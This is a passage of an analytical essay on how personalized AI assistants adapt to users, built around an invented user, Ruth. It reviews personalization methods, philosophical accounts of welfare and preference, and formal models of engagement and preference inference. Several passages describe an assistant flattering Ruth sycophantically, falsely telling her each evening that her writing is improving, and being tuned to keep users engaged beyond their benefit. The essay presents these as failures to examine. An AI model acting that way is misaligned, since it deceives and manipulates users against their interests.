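# How to tell whether a personalized AI model serves its user or only imitates them

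## How models are personalized and what they may be adapting to

A personalized language model's answers depend on information about the individual user. Two people can ask the same chatbot the same question and get different replies because the software keeps a record of what each has asked and disclosed before. Users provide some of that information directly, and the system infers other details, as Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study of people seeking relationship advice. Recommender systems, which pick the next video or product to show someone, worked this way before chatbots did, and researchers have long worried that they shape people's tastes as well as adapt to them.

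Personalization saves users from repeating themselves and can make help fit them better. An answer that fits may move the user towards what they would want on reflection, or it may only reproduce their style, habits or opinions without advancing their interests. The second kind of adaptation is mimicry, and at first it can please the user as much as real help does.

### Four methods

The simplest method is to put a description of the user in the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers. This leaves the model itself unchanged. Developers usually put the description in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's question. Akbulut and colleagues had participants fill in a long survey and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn the results into prose, so that a score of 4 out of 5 on one scale became "often stays on task". For another group, they used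 a running summary of the person's earlier conversations, regenerated at the end of each day. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 530 people in 52 countries, tried both a bare statement of details such as age, gender and employment, and a fuller profile that GPT-4o wrote from each person's past conversations and ratings.

A year of conversations makes a very long prompt, and most of it is irrelevant to any one question. Retrieval searches the stored conversations and adds only the relevant passages to the prompt. The model then answers much as if the user had pasted them in. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that performance is limited by the quality of the retriever. If the search misses the chat in which someone mentioned a nut allergy, the model may suggest a recipe with nuts. Memory systems also write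 and update their own entries, which is why *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) counts them as a separate line of work.

Training on one user's ratings changes the model itself. The raw material is pairs of answers to the same prompt, where the user preferred one to the other. A common procedure, Direct Preference Optimization, adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the preferred answer $y_1$ to a prompt $x$ becomes more probable and the rejected answer $y_2$ less so. Training pushes up this margin:

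$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ may drift from $\pi_0$. Kirk and colleagues make the probabilities depend on the user too. Each user $u$ gets a string of ten "soft tokens", which are learned numbers placed before the prompt that don't correspond to actual words. The string is a weighted mix of components $V$ that all users share, $e_u = V \cdot w_u$, and only the weights $w_u$ are specific to the user. Other people's ratings can therefore help personalize the model for someone who has given few, and a newcomer who has given none gets a generic string.

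Individual training needs a good deal of data per person, takes more computing than prompting or retrieval, and can overfit, treating the accidents of a few ratings as lasting tastes. Once the model is in use, however, prompting can take more computing. In the PRISM-X experiment, the prompting method used 38 times as many tokens (the word-pieces a model processes) when producing answers.

Kirk and colleagues also compared the personal model with two alternatives. One was the generic baseline, the same model answering without any information about the user. The other was pooled tuning, which trains a model on many people's preferences together, without adapting it to the individual. Pooled tuning can look surprisingly personal because people who ask a certain kind of question often like a certain kind of answer, so the question alone helps predict which answer the user will like. If a user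 prefers an individually tuned model to the generic baseline, the reason may be that it gives answers most people like better, and information about this particular user may have contributed very little.

The remaining method leaves every model as it is and chooses among them for each user. The 2024 PRISM dataset, on which the later experiment builds, contains a rudimentary version of this method. Participants wrote an opening message, rated replies from up to four models, and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. They chose after seeing only one short reply from each, because the researchers had told the models to keep replies under 50 words.

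### What the large assistants do

Consumer assistants in late 2026 rely mostly on methods that work through the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions that the user writes), stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches the history only when relevant context is likely to improve the answer. *Dreaming* describes a background process, which OpenAI upgraded in June 2026, that works through many chats and keeps a summary up to date. For example, once a trip to Singapore is over, the process changes the summary to describe it in the past tense. OpenAI may also train on personal users' chats if they leave the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. As the name suggests, this is closer to pooled tuning than to training a model for one person.

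Anthropic's Claude saves its memory as separate topics during a chat and, on paid plans, retrieves passages from old conversations, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. With Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini checks whether custom instructions, past chats or data from apps such as Gmail and YouTube could help with an answer. In November 2026 Google began letting users read and edit a summary of what Gemini has stored, sorted under headings such as work, relationships and interests (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*). Microsoft says its Copilot assistant has a similar memory, which automatically collects key details from earlier chats. Tuning a model on a single person's ratings is still mostly a research method. Gemini users choose which model to use from a menu.

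Users can also produce a rough generic baseline. Google's Gemini has a "Try without personalization" option that regenerates an answer, and ChatGPT and Claude both allow chats that don't use memory. The comparison is clean only in a new chat, because Gemini can still use earlier parts of a conversation after the user turns personalization off partway through.

OpenAI's own demonstration illustrates the difference. A user asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure from "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist covering several camera makers and leaves the user to work out what is compatible. With memory, it starts from the user's Sony camera, its housing and its two kinds of flash, and recommends a particular trigger. OpenAI picked the example to show the product at its best, but this use of memory is hard to object to, because the user needed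 a part that fits, and which part fits depends on their equipment.

### Five things a model can track

Requests like the one about the camera are easy because everything about the user supports the same answer. For harder requests, the method of personalization does not determine what the model is adapting to. A profile can contain "likes short answers" or "is trying to learn to write", and these lines call for different help.

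Ruth, an invented user, works for a small charity and has used an AI assistant for a year. She always asks for finished drafts, never for comments, and responds warmly to praise. Early on, she mentioned that she wants to learn to write well because she is tired of depending on other people for every report. On Monday, she pastes in rough notes for a funding appeal due on Friday and asks the assistant to turn them into something she can send.

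If the model tracks Ruth's style, it writes an appeal that sounds like her, with short sentences, her favourite phrases, and her habit of leaving the request for money to the last paragraph.

A model can also adapt to past behaviour, meaning what Ruth does and asks for rather than how the prose sounds. She has taken a finished draft every time, so the model gives her another one, perhaps a very good one, without comments.

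A model that tracks momentary approval produces whatever she will like right now. It sends the draft with a message telling her that the notes were already superb and hardly needed work. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or the case warrant. Training on ratings can push a model toward sycophancy because the ratings record what people liked at the time. Kirk and colleagues found that preference tuning made their models more sycophantic, and that people rewarded the trait in short-term evaluations.

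Ruth's reflective preference is what she would want after informed and unhurried thought. To serve it, the assistant would point out that the request for money comes too late, ask her to rewrite the opening herself, and offer to review her attempt, since Friday is four days off and she has said things about learning that suggest she would want this. Ruth might well find this irritating on a Monday evening. The assistant could also be wrong about what she would want, because it is relying on a stated preference, something she said she wanted, from a single remark a year ago, and she may have changed her mind since.

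Finally, Ruth's welfare is how well her life goes, which may differ from what she wants even on reflection. Suppose she has just come back to work after an illness, and she would still choose to spend every evening this week on the appeal if she thought it over calmly. An assistant that tracked her welfare might write the draft for her, suggest an early night and propose a short writing exercise for the following week. Some people would find that overbearing, and there is an old dispute about whether considered wishes or welfare should take priority in such a case.

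A model that follows Ruth's habits and one that tracks her welfare could write the same draft, word for word, so someone who saw only the draft could not tell which model wrote it. They would have to see what the model does when Ruth is well again and has a free week, with her habits unchanged. The model that follows her habits would still send the finished draft, while the one that tracks her welfare would probably start teaching her.

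Sometimes an answer should resemble the user. If Ruth wants help with a condolence letter to an old friend, the letter should sound like her, and smooth, generic prose would be a failure. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to draft an update for their manager, and the memory already contains who the manager is and how that person likes updates written. Matching a style is part of that job too, but the style is the one the manager prefers. Resemblance becomes mimicry when it does the user no good. Ruth's indirect way of getting to the point may be right for the condolence letter, but in the funding appeal it may cost the charity money.

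### Why the cheap measures come first

Style, past behaviour and momentary approval are easy and inexpensive to measure because the evidence is already in the logs or takes seconds to collect. A program can measure style by comparing a draft with the user's old emails. To test for past behaviour, researchers can hide a person's latest request and check whether the model predicts it. Users can show approval with one click. The PRISM dataset holds 68,371 ratings from 1,500 people. In the follow-up experiment, 530 participants were paid £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes each, or about £5,500 in total.

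The companies have the same incentive to measure what they can check. In *Dreaming*, OpenAI says memory should carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current. Each goal can be tested with questions that have fairly clear right answers, such as whether a vegetarian gets vegetarian meal suggestions. These are sensible tests of memory, but an assistant that wrote all of Ruth's drafts forever could pass them. The memory might also include her wish to learn, but then it would hold two conflicting preferences, and a test of whether the model follows preferences would need another rule for deciding which should prevail.

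Logs don't contain Ruth's reflective preference, because it concerns what she would want under conditions that may never have arisen. Researchers would have to create similar conditions by showing her the alternatives, explaining their likely results, and giving her time before asking what she wants. Their explanation could still sway her answer. Measuring welfare takes even longer. It may be months before researchers can tell whether Ruth is better off for having learned to write. By then her job, her health and much else will have changed, so researchers need a comparison group to separate the assistant's effect from everything else.

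A trial by Akbulut and colleagues gives some idea of what a study with a comparison group costs. They followed 992 people through an intake survey and five daily sessions that averaged 26 minutes; the survey was about as long as one session. At $20 an hour plus a $4 bonus, that comes to roughly $56 a person and $55,000 in all, not counting people who dropped out. They could measure outcomes such as how close people felt to the AI, how much they disclosed and whether they regretted disclosing it, but five days is too short to tell whether anyone's relationships improved.

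An assistant that aimed at its user's welfare might also lack the facts it needs. By default, Claude's memory leaves out health, religion, politics and other sensitive subjects unless the user chooses to include them. There are good privacy reasons for this, but Ruth's illness determines whether the assistant should write the draft for her or teach her to write it.

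## What it means to serve someone: preferences, reflection and welfare

An assistant that knew all about Ruth's illness would still need to know what it means to help her. It might mean giving Ruth what she chooses, what she says she wants, or what she would want if she knew more. Some philosophers hold instead that help should make her happier, or bring her things that are good for anyone whether or not they want them. These standards agree for most requests but not for the funding appeal, so we can't judge whether the model that wrote Ruth's draft did well until we choose between them.

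### Choices and words

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. If Ruth takes a finished draft when she could have had comments, her revealed preference is for the draft. The main argument for relying on revealed preference is that people have to give something up when they choose, but not when they say what they want. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, gives the example of people who say they want a town centre with independent bookshops but order online until the bookshops go bust. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, wants to replace revealed preference but admits that this is hard because it is a simple, robust and detailed source of information that is available for everyone. For example, an assistant's logs may hold thousands of Ruth's choices but only one remark about what she hopes to learn.

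Machine learning researchers use a softened version. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person picks option $c$ grows with the exponential of its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

$U$ is how much the person values the outcome, and $\beta$ here measures how reliably they choose what they value. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always taking the best option. If a draft is worth one unit more to Ruth than comments are, she takes the draft about 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and about 95% when $\beta = 3$.

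The model allows for slips, but it treats them as noise that averages out over many choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from what they value in systematic ways. If Ruth takes the draft on all fifty tired evenings, the software assigns a higher probability each time to her not caring about learning to write, so more data of the same kind makes the error worse. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferences cannot be identified from behaviour alone.

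Ruth also said, once, that she wants to learn. The best case for considering stated preferences like this one is that people can choose only among the options in front of them. If the assistant never offers to teach Ruth, we can't tell from her choices whether she would have accepted. But she can describe an option that nobody has offered, and she can also give a reason for wanting it ("I'm tired of depending on other people").

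But people often describe the person they would like to be. Stafford calls his own stated taste in music "pretentious blathering" and contrasts it with the record of what he actually plays. Ruth's remark could also describe who she would like to be, and the assistant can't tell from the remark alone.

### What a better-informed Ruth would want

People's choices and words can both rest on a mistake. Suppose Ruth takes finished drafts because she wrongly believes she has no talent for writing. Her choices and her words will then both differ from what she would want if she knew the truth. Several philosophers have therefore identified a person's good with what the person would want without such mistakes.

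Henry Sidgwick set out an early version in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), although he ended up a hedonist. He described someone's good on the whole as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to them. Richard Brandt proposed a more procedural version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), which he named cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Desires that depended on not thinking about their effects would fade, and those that survive count as rational.

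Peter Railton refined this idea in his 1986 paper "Moral Realism" by asking what a fully informed person would want their actual self to seek. In his example, Lonnie feels wretched while travelling abroad and craves a glass of milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Similarly, a fully informed Ruth would already know how to open a funding appeal, so she would have no use for comments herself, but she might still want the actual Ruth to get them.

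All these views are attractive because they correct a person's factual errors while still relying on the person's own concerns, so nobody else decides for Ruth that writing matters.

In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel doubted that the informed adviser could exist. To rank the lives open to someone, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives can only be lived without knowing what the others are like. Part of living in a closed religious community, for instance, is not knowing what life outside is like. If the adviser samples the lives in sequence, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones, and if she forgets each before starting the next, it is hard to see how she could compare them. Sobel added that an adviser used to perfect knowledge might be horrified by her actual self's limited life and wish it over.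 In "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), Connie Rosati questioned the adviser's authority. That much information would change Ruth's character, perhaps beyond recognition, and Rosati saw no reason why Ruth should defer to the person she would become.

David Enoch raised a different problem in "Why Idealize?" (2005). People normally improve the conditions for a judgement, as when they read a thermometer in good light, because this makes the judgement more accurate about a fact that doesn't depend on it. Someone who thinks Ruth's desires settle what is good for her can't give that reason for appealing to the desires she would have if better informed, because on their view there is no independent fact for those desires to match. Sobel, who is sympathetic to desire theories despite his earlier criticism, replied in 2009 that information improves a person's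 grasp of the thing they want. A desire for milk based on a false belief about what it will do is in a sense not a desire for that milk.

I think this reply works best for modest amounts of information, which is also the only kind that researchers can supply.

They can tell Ruth a few relevant facts and give her a week to think. Most of Sobel's and Rosati's objections have little force here, because Ruth is still recognizably herself after learning four facts. But a fifth fact might change her answer again.

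### Whether there is a true preference underneath

When people's choices look irrational, many behavioural economists try to reconstruct what they would have chosen without the errors, and use that as the measure of their welfare. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that in many cases there are no error-free preferences to reconstruct.

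Experiments show that an irrelevant detail can change what people want. In one, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who picked in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, chose unhealthy snacks more often, even when the delivery time was the same. The choices in both experiments are inconsistent, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, or whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack is the mistake.

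The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who made "nudges" famous, would judge what is good for people by what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine such a person. Joe is an ordinary man who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with all those powers added. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there is no formula for weighing health against enjoyment, so reasoning may not settle the choice. He still feels drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by choosing it, so removing Joe's errors has not uncovered a stable preference. Infante and colleagues conclude that purifying preferences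 in this way assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the critics' targets, denied that his view needs a rational agent inside each person. *On the Econ within* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach it attacks. *The econ within or the econ above* offers a defence based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. Ruth wants to learn to write, may well believe that finished drafts keep her from learning, and asks for finished drafts. Those attitudes clash, and we can describe the clash without assuming that there is a second, wiser Ruth inside her head.

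This defence helps when the rest of a person's commitments favour one way out. Ruth has two ways out, because she could stop asking for drafts or give up on learning to write. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, a customer who pays more has almost certainly made a mistake. Ruth's choice between a draft and a lesson falls somewhere between the choice of energy tariff and the choice of cake.

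### Happiness and objective goods

Hedonists judge help by its effect on a person's experience, so they don't need to search for a true preference. On their view, an assistant serves Ruth if her life contains more enjoyment and less misery because of it. The best argument for this view is that it is hard to see how something could be good for a person if it never affected how their life felt.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people who consider the offer want to do things as well as feel that they have done them. It is easy to build a smaller version with a chatbot, which could tell Ruth every evening that her writing is getting better when it isn't. She might go to bed happier for years.

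Measuring happiness also brings back some of the instability that hedonists hoped to escape. Infante and colleagues cite research in which people judging their overall life satisfaction gave extra weight to whatever had their attention at the time. Asking Ruth how she feels at several points in the day would reduce the problem but would still rely on her own reports.

Other philosophers think that some things, such as knowledge, friendship, health and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Derek Parfit named this the objective list theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Much of its support comes from adaptive preferences, which are wishes that have narrowed to what a person can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen discussed a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal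 famine, in which nearly half the widowers but hardly any widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen thought the widows reported fewer problems because they were used to deprivation and had come to expect little.

If Sen is right, choices, statements and reported happiness can all mislead in the same direction. Informed desire is a somewhat better guide, but information alone may not restore a hope that someone gave up long ago. Personalization adds a difficulty because users also adapt to the assistant. After another year of receiving finished drafts, Ruth may stop wanting to write at all. The model would then fit her preferences more closely than before, and it would have helped to produce them. Such changes aren't always bad. A person may come to love opera because a recommender kept playing it, and be glad that they did.

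The strongest objection to an objective list is that it can ignore what the person cares about. Railton thought a conception of someone's good would be intolerably alienated if that good could fail to engage them at all. If Ruth gains a skill that she never wanted, never enjoys and wouldn't value after any amount of reflection, it is odd to insist that the assistant has benefited her.

### The charge of paternalism

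Most people would first object that none of this is the assistant's business, since Ruth is an adult and she asked for a draft. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good does not justify compelling them, partly because they usually know their own circumstances better than anyone who would interfere. An assistant with a one-paragraph memory of Ruth has little basis for claiming to know her circumstances better than she does.

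Sunstein and Thaler reply that influence is often unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put some food at the front, and customers will take more of it. Likewise, an assistant has to open with something, and whether it opens with a draft or a question will affect what Ruth does next. That seems correct, but it doesn't settle how the assistant should use its influence. Infante and colleagues discuss Hausman and Brynn Welch's 2010 distinction between rational persuasion and "shaping", which exploits flaws in people's decision-making. The assistant uses persuasion if it reminds Ruth of her wish to learn and asks whether she would like to try the opening first. It shapes her choice if it presents the lesson as the only option because she usually accepts the first thing offered, even if she benefits.

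Robert Sugden, one of the three critics of purification, went further and abandoned hidden preferences as a standard. In *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, Collins writes that Sugden's book replaces the usual utilitarian basis of welfare economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that people could each agree to. In Ruth's case, this approach would put more weight on whether she can easily get a draft, a lesson or both than on which she ends up with.

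But the paternalism objection is mainly about what an assistant may do, so researchers can still study how the help affected Ruth. Infante and colleagues make the same distinction in economics, where one can measure welfare without assuming that governments should impose whatever increases it. A study could find that lessons would have been better for Ruth and that the assistant was still right to send the draft she asked for.

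### What algorithms learn from behaviour

Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani brought this debate to recommender systems in a March 2022 article. CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarizes their central point: watching someone's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them. Their proposals, quoted in afairless's *Preferences in Recommender Systems* (2023), include asking people what they want and using models that separate motives, behaviours and outcomes. In Ruth's case, the behaviour is taking the draft, the motive may be tiredness, and one outcome is that she still can't write an appeal by herself. A system that records only the behaviour misses both the motive and the outcome.

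*Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, attributes the error to designers who train algorithms on what users do and assume that this shows both what users rationally prefer (their "normative preferences") and what will improve their lives. But behaviour also reflects habit, haste and how the options were arranged. People save more if their employer takes pension contributions out of future raises than if the contributions reduce their present income. An algorithm trained on the first scheme would infer that people like saving, and one trained on the second would infer that they don't.

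Algorithms also observe people at the moment of choice, when immediate rewards are strongest. Morewedge and colleagues describe Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow shows that the algorithm recommends. The watch list isn't necessarily the real preference, since someone can sincerely enjoy an undemanding show after work. Interrupting the habit gives better evidence. When researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, the users reported higher well-being and afterwards used Facebook 22% less, so some of their earlier use was apparently habit.

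Morewedge and colleagues think that asking people about their preferences can help but cannot fully replace observing their behaviour, because people often lack access to the processes behind their intuitive decisions. Someone can report that one plate of nachos is better than another without knowing why. Similarly, Ruth may be right that she preferred the assistant's answer on Tuesday but wrong that she preferred it for its honesty. Morewedge and colleagues recommend combining stated preferences with behaviour, observing people over longer periods, and looking for where the two kinds of evidence differ. They still assume that normative preferences exist. Sunstein is one of these colleagues, and the argument about SuperReasoner applies here as much as it did to his work with Thaler.

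Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the view that an AI system aligned with one person should maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences. Preferences change, conflict across contexts, and depend on reasons and values that a single utility score leaves out. The researchers would hold a narrow tool to standards suited to its task, and a general assistant to "the normative ideal of a good assistant", as agreed on by the people affected. People already judge human professionals this way, and do not consider an editor good simply because the client is satisfied with the edits.

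*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a person who marks one of two essays as better may be judging its quality as an essay rather than saying which one they want. Training also captures those judgements at one date, while the person keeps changing. The industry usually defends recommender systems by treating satisfied preferences as the measure of users' welfare. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) question this defence and argue that these systems lack a coherent normative foundation.

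The good-assistant ideal handles Ruth's case sensibly, but anyone testing personalization still has to find out what Ruth wants, because a good assistant would treat her differently from a colleague who has no wish to learn. And if a company writes the ideal by itself, users may get the company's idea of a good assistant.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI companies have written such ideals. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing, including their long-term flourishing. It asks Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and warns against fostering excessive reliance and assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

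Under the constitution's test of reflective preference, relying on Claude is fine if the user would still approve of it after thinking it over. A user who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want a programming lesson. The constitution treats the case differently if the user has said they want to improve their own abilities. Ruth said so once, a year ago, and the constitution gives no rule for how long such a remark should count. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, also cautions that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution's ideals.

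OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five core values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. The others are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revised spec has a new subsection on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer.

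*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage closest to Ruth's problem. In it, OpenAI writes that a model that optimizes for immediate approval fails people where they most need it, and that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If someone is about to send an angry email they may regret, the model can raise that possibility, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

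Both companies would therefore have the assistant mention the lesson and let Ruth decide. OpenAI warns more explicitly against acting on a guess, while Anthropic gives more prominence to the user's long-term flourishing. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Evaluations could have the same problem. A test built from angry emails could show that a model pauses when it should, but not how it responds to a tired user who has asked for the same thing fifty times.

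### What would count as evidence

Each standard calls for different observations of Ruth.

| Standard | Evidence that the assistant served her |
|---|---|
| Revealed preference | She keeps choosing its help when other kinds of help are just as easy to get. |
| Stated preference | When researchers ask what kind of help she wants, she describes the kind it gives. |
| Informed desire | She still wants its help after learning what the alternatives lead to and taking time to think. |
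| Happiness | Her days go better, by her own reports over several months, than those of similar people without it. |
| Objective goods | She writes better, stays healthier or sees more of her friends, whatever she thinks of the assistant. |

Ruth's thumbs-up on Monday's draft provides little evidence about any row. Even an economist who trusts only people's choices would want to know what alternatives she turned down.

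Some findings would count as success on every standard. The simplest cases are the cheaper tariff for the same energy and a flash trigger that fits the camera. The funding appeal would need more evidence. Suppose Ruth tries drafts and coaching, learns what each has done for other people, and chooses coaching. Three months later she says she would choose it again, she has enjoyed her evenings at least as much as before, and she can write an appeal that raises money. A believer in revealed preference can accept this result because an informed choice is still a choice, and her later endorsement, her enjoyment and her skill meet the other standards. The assistant would fail on every standard if she abandoned it once she had a real alternative, regretted having used it, felt worse and had lost skills.

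Mixed results are more likely. Ruth might choose finished drafts over coaching, endorse that choice after a week's thought, feel content, and slowly lose the ability to write without help. Only someone who holds an objective list theory of welfare would have to call that a failure, and averaging the measures into one score would hide the disagreement between them. Her considered answer might also depend on whether the researchers describe the drafts or the coaching first. In that case, she may have no settled preference, and any ranking based on her answers would reflect the order of the descriptions.

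## Why behaviour alone cannot show what a user wants

Fifty finished drafts don't show whether Ruth wants drafts or is just too tired to turn them down, and another fifty often won't settle the question. Formal work on the problem gives three reasons: people keep doing things after they stop benefiting from them, any behaviour fits many different sets of wants, and a system that adapts to people can also change what they want.

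### Staying longer and gaining less

Companies that can't see whether people are better off often measure engagement instead, usually as time spent or items consumed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. That would have been fine if the bowl had held salad, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the chips away.

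The model was developed for feeds of posts and videos, but it also fits a chat assistant that ends each reply by offering something more. Suppose Ruth has her funding appeal, and the assistant offers a shorter version, then one for regular donors, then a choice of subject lines. Each exchange counts as one item, like a post or video in a feed.

The model divides the user into two systems. The reflective system gets an average value $v$ from each item until it has had enough. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that it would still gain from the next. $W$ is what the user could have got by spending the same time elsewhere. The impulsive system reacts only to the item in front of it. With probability $p$, the item appeals to it so much that the user takes the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness"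 of the content.

The expected length of a session has two parts. Let $L$ be the number of items before the reflective system has had enough. The first item always counts, and with probability $q$ the user is then back where they started, so $L = 1 + qL$, which gives $L = 1/(1-q)$. Let $M$ be the number of items the user takes after that. Another one follows with probability $p$, and then the same thing can happen again, so $M = p(1 + M)$, which gives $M = p/(1-p)$. The expected length $T$ is the sum:

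$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each item in the first part brings a net gain of $v - W$. Each item in the second part brings nothing and still uses up time worth $W$. The expected net utility $S$ is therefore

$$S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

A user with foresight who expects $S$ to be negative doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose an item is worth 1.5 and the user's time is worth 1.

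| Version | $p$ | $q$ | Expected length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish | 2/3 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Useful for longer | 0.5 | 5/6 | 7 | 2 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 if the user came | −0.5 if the user came |

A company that tested the second and third versions against the original would see the average session grow from six items to seven in both cases, even though one version cuts the benefit to the user by two thirds and the other raises it by a third.

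Even the full distribution of session lengths can fail to show which of two services is better for the user. The distributions differ slightly in this example, but $p$ and $q$ affect session length in the same way, so swapping their values leaves the distribution unchanged. If $v$ is 3.5, a service with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$ gives the user a net utility of 11.5. With the values swapped, the net utility is 1.

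With $p = 0.75$, the user would lose by coming, so a user with foresight quits. If the company raises $p$ gradually from the original version, sessions lengthen steadily to 7.5 items. The user's net utility has then fallen to zero, and the user quits entirely, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". Users with less to do elsewhere keep coming at higher values of $p$. If $W$ is 0.8, the very moreish version still leaves the user with a gain of 1.1, so the company loses some users while the average session among the rest rises to eight items.

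Moreishness can benefit the user, because the things that make people want one more item can also make the items better. Suppose $v$ rises with $p$, from 1.5 when $p = 0$ towards 2.5 as $p$ approaches 1, with $q$ still at 0.8. The user then does best when $p$ is about 0.55, but engagement peaks when $p$ is about 0.87, where the user gains nothing. Engagement and utility can also diverge without any impulsive behaviour, as when a service offers a long series of instructional videos where one short one would have done, or an assistant needs nine exchanges to fix a spreadsheet. Engagement is a fair guide to utility when little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

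Other data can separate the cases. If users took seven items but say they wanted five, the two unwanted items imply that $p = 2/3$. If they say they wanted six, $p = 1/2$. Satisfaction surveys also help, because the model's formulas give an average gain from a ten-item session of about 0.4 under the more moreish version and 2.8 under the one that stays useful for longer. A company could insert a pause and count how many users leave then, or check whether fewer are coming back.

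These methods work only if the model is roughly right about people. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can predict how much they will gain from a visit. They also treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's actual ones and give the impulsive system's enjoyment no weight. Anyone who doubts that people have settled reflective preferences will doubt this second assumption too.

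### Any behaviour fits any set of wants

Kleinberg and colleagues could tell good engagement from bad because they assumed that people go wrong in a particular way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without that kind of assumption.

They describe a person with two components. The reward function $R$ gives the value the person puts on each action in each situation. The planner $F$ turns those values into behaviour $b$, and it contains all the person's skill, haste and bias:

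$$F(R) = b$$

The observer sees $b$ and has to work out both $F$ and $R$, which amounts to solving one equation with two unknowns. For any reward function, even an absurd one on which Ruth hates charities, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly what Ruth does, so the pair fits her behaviour perfectly. This holds even if the observer already knows what Ruth would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer can't help.

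Several simple pairs fit Ruth's behaviour. In one, she wants nothing and acts purely from habit. In another, she always wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake, which is revealed preference taken literally. In a third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and fails every time. Whatever the correct explanation is, its reverse also fits. If Ruth wants to learn to write and is too tired in the evenings, her behaviour fits equally well with a Ruth who wants never to learn and whose errors run the other way.

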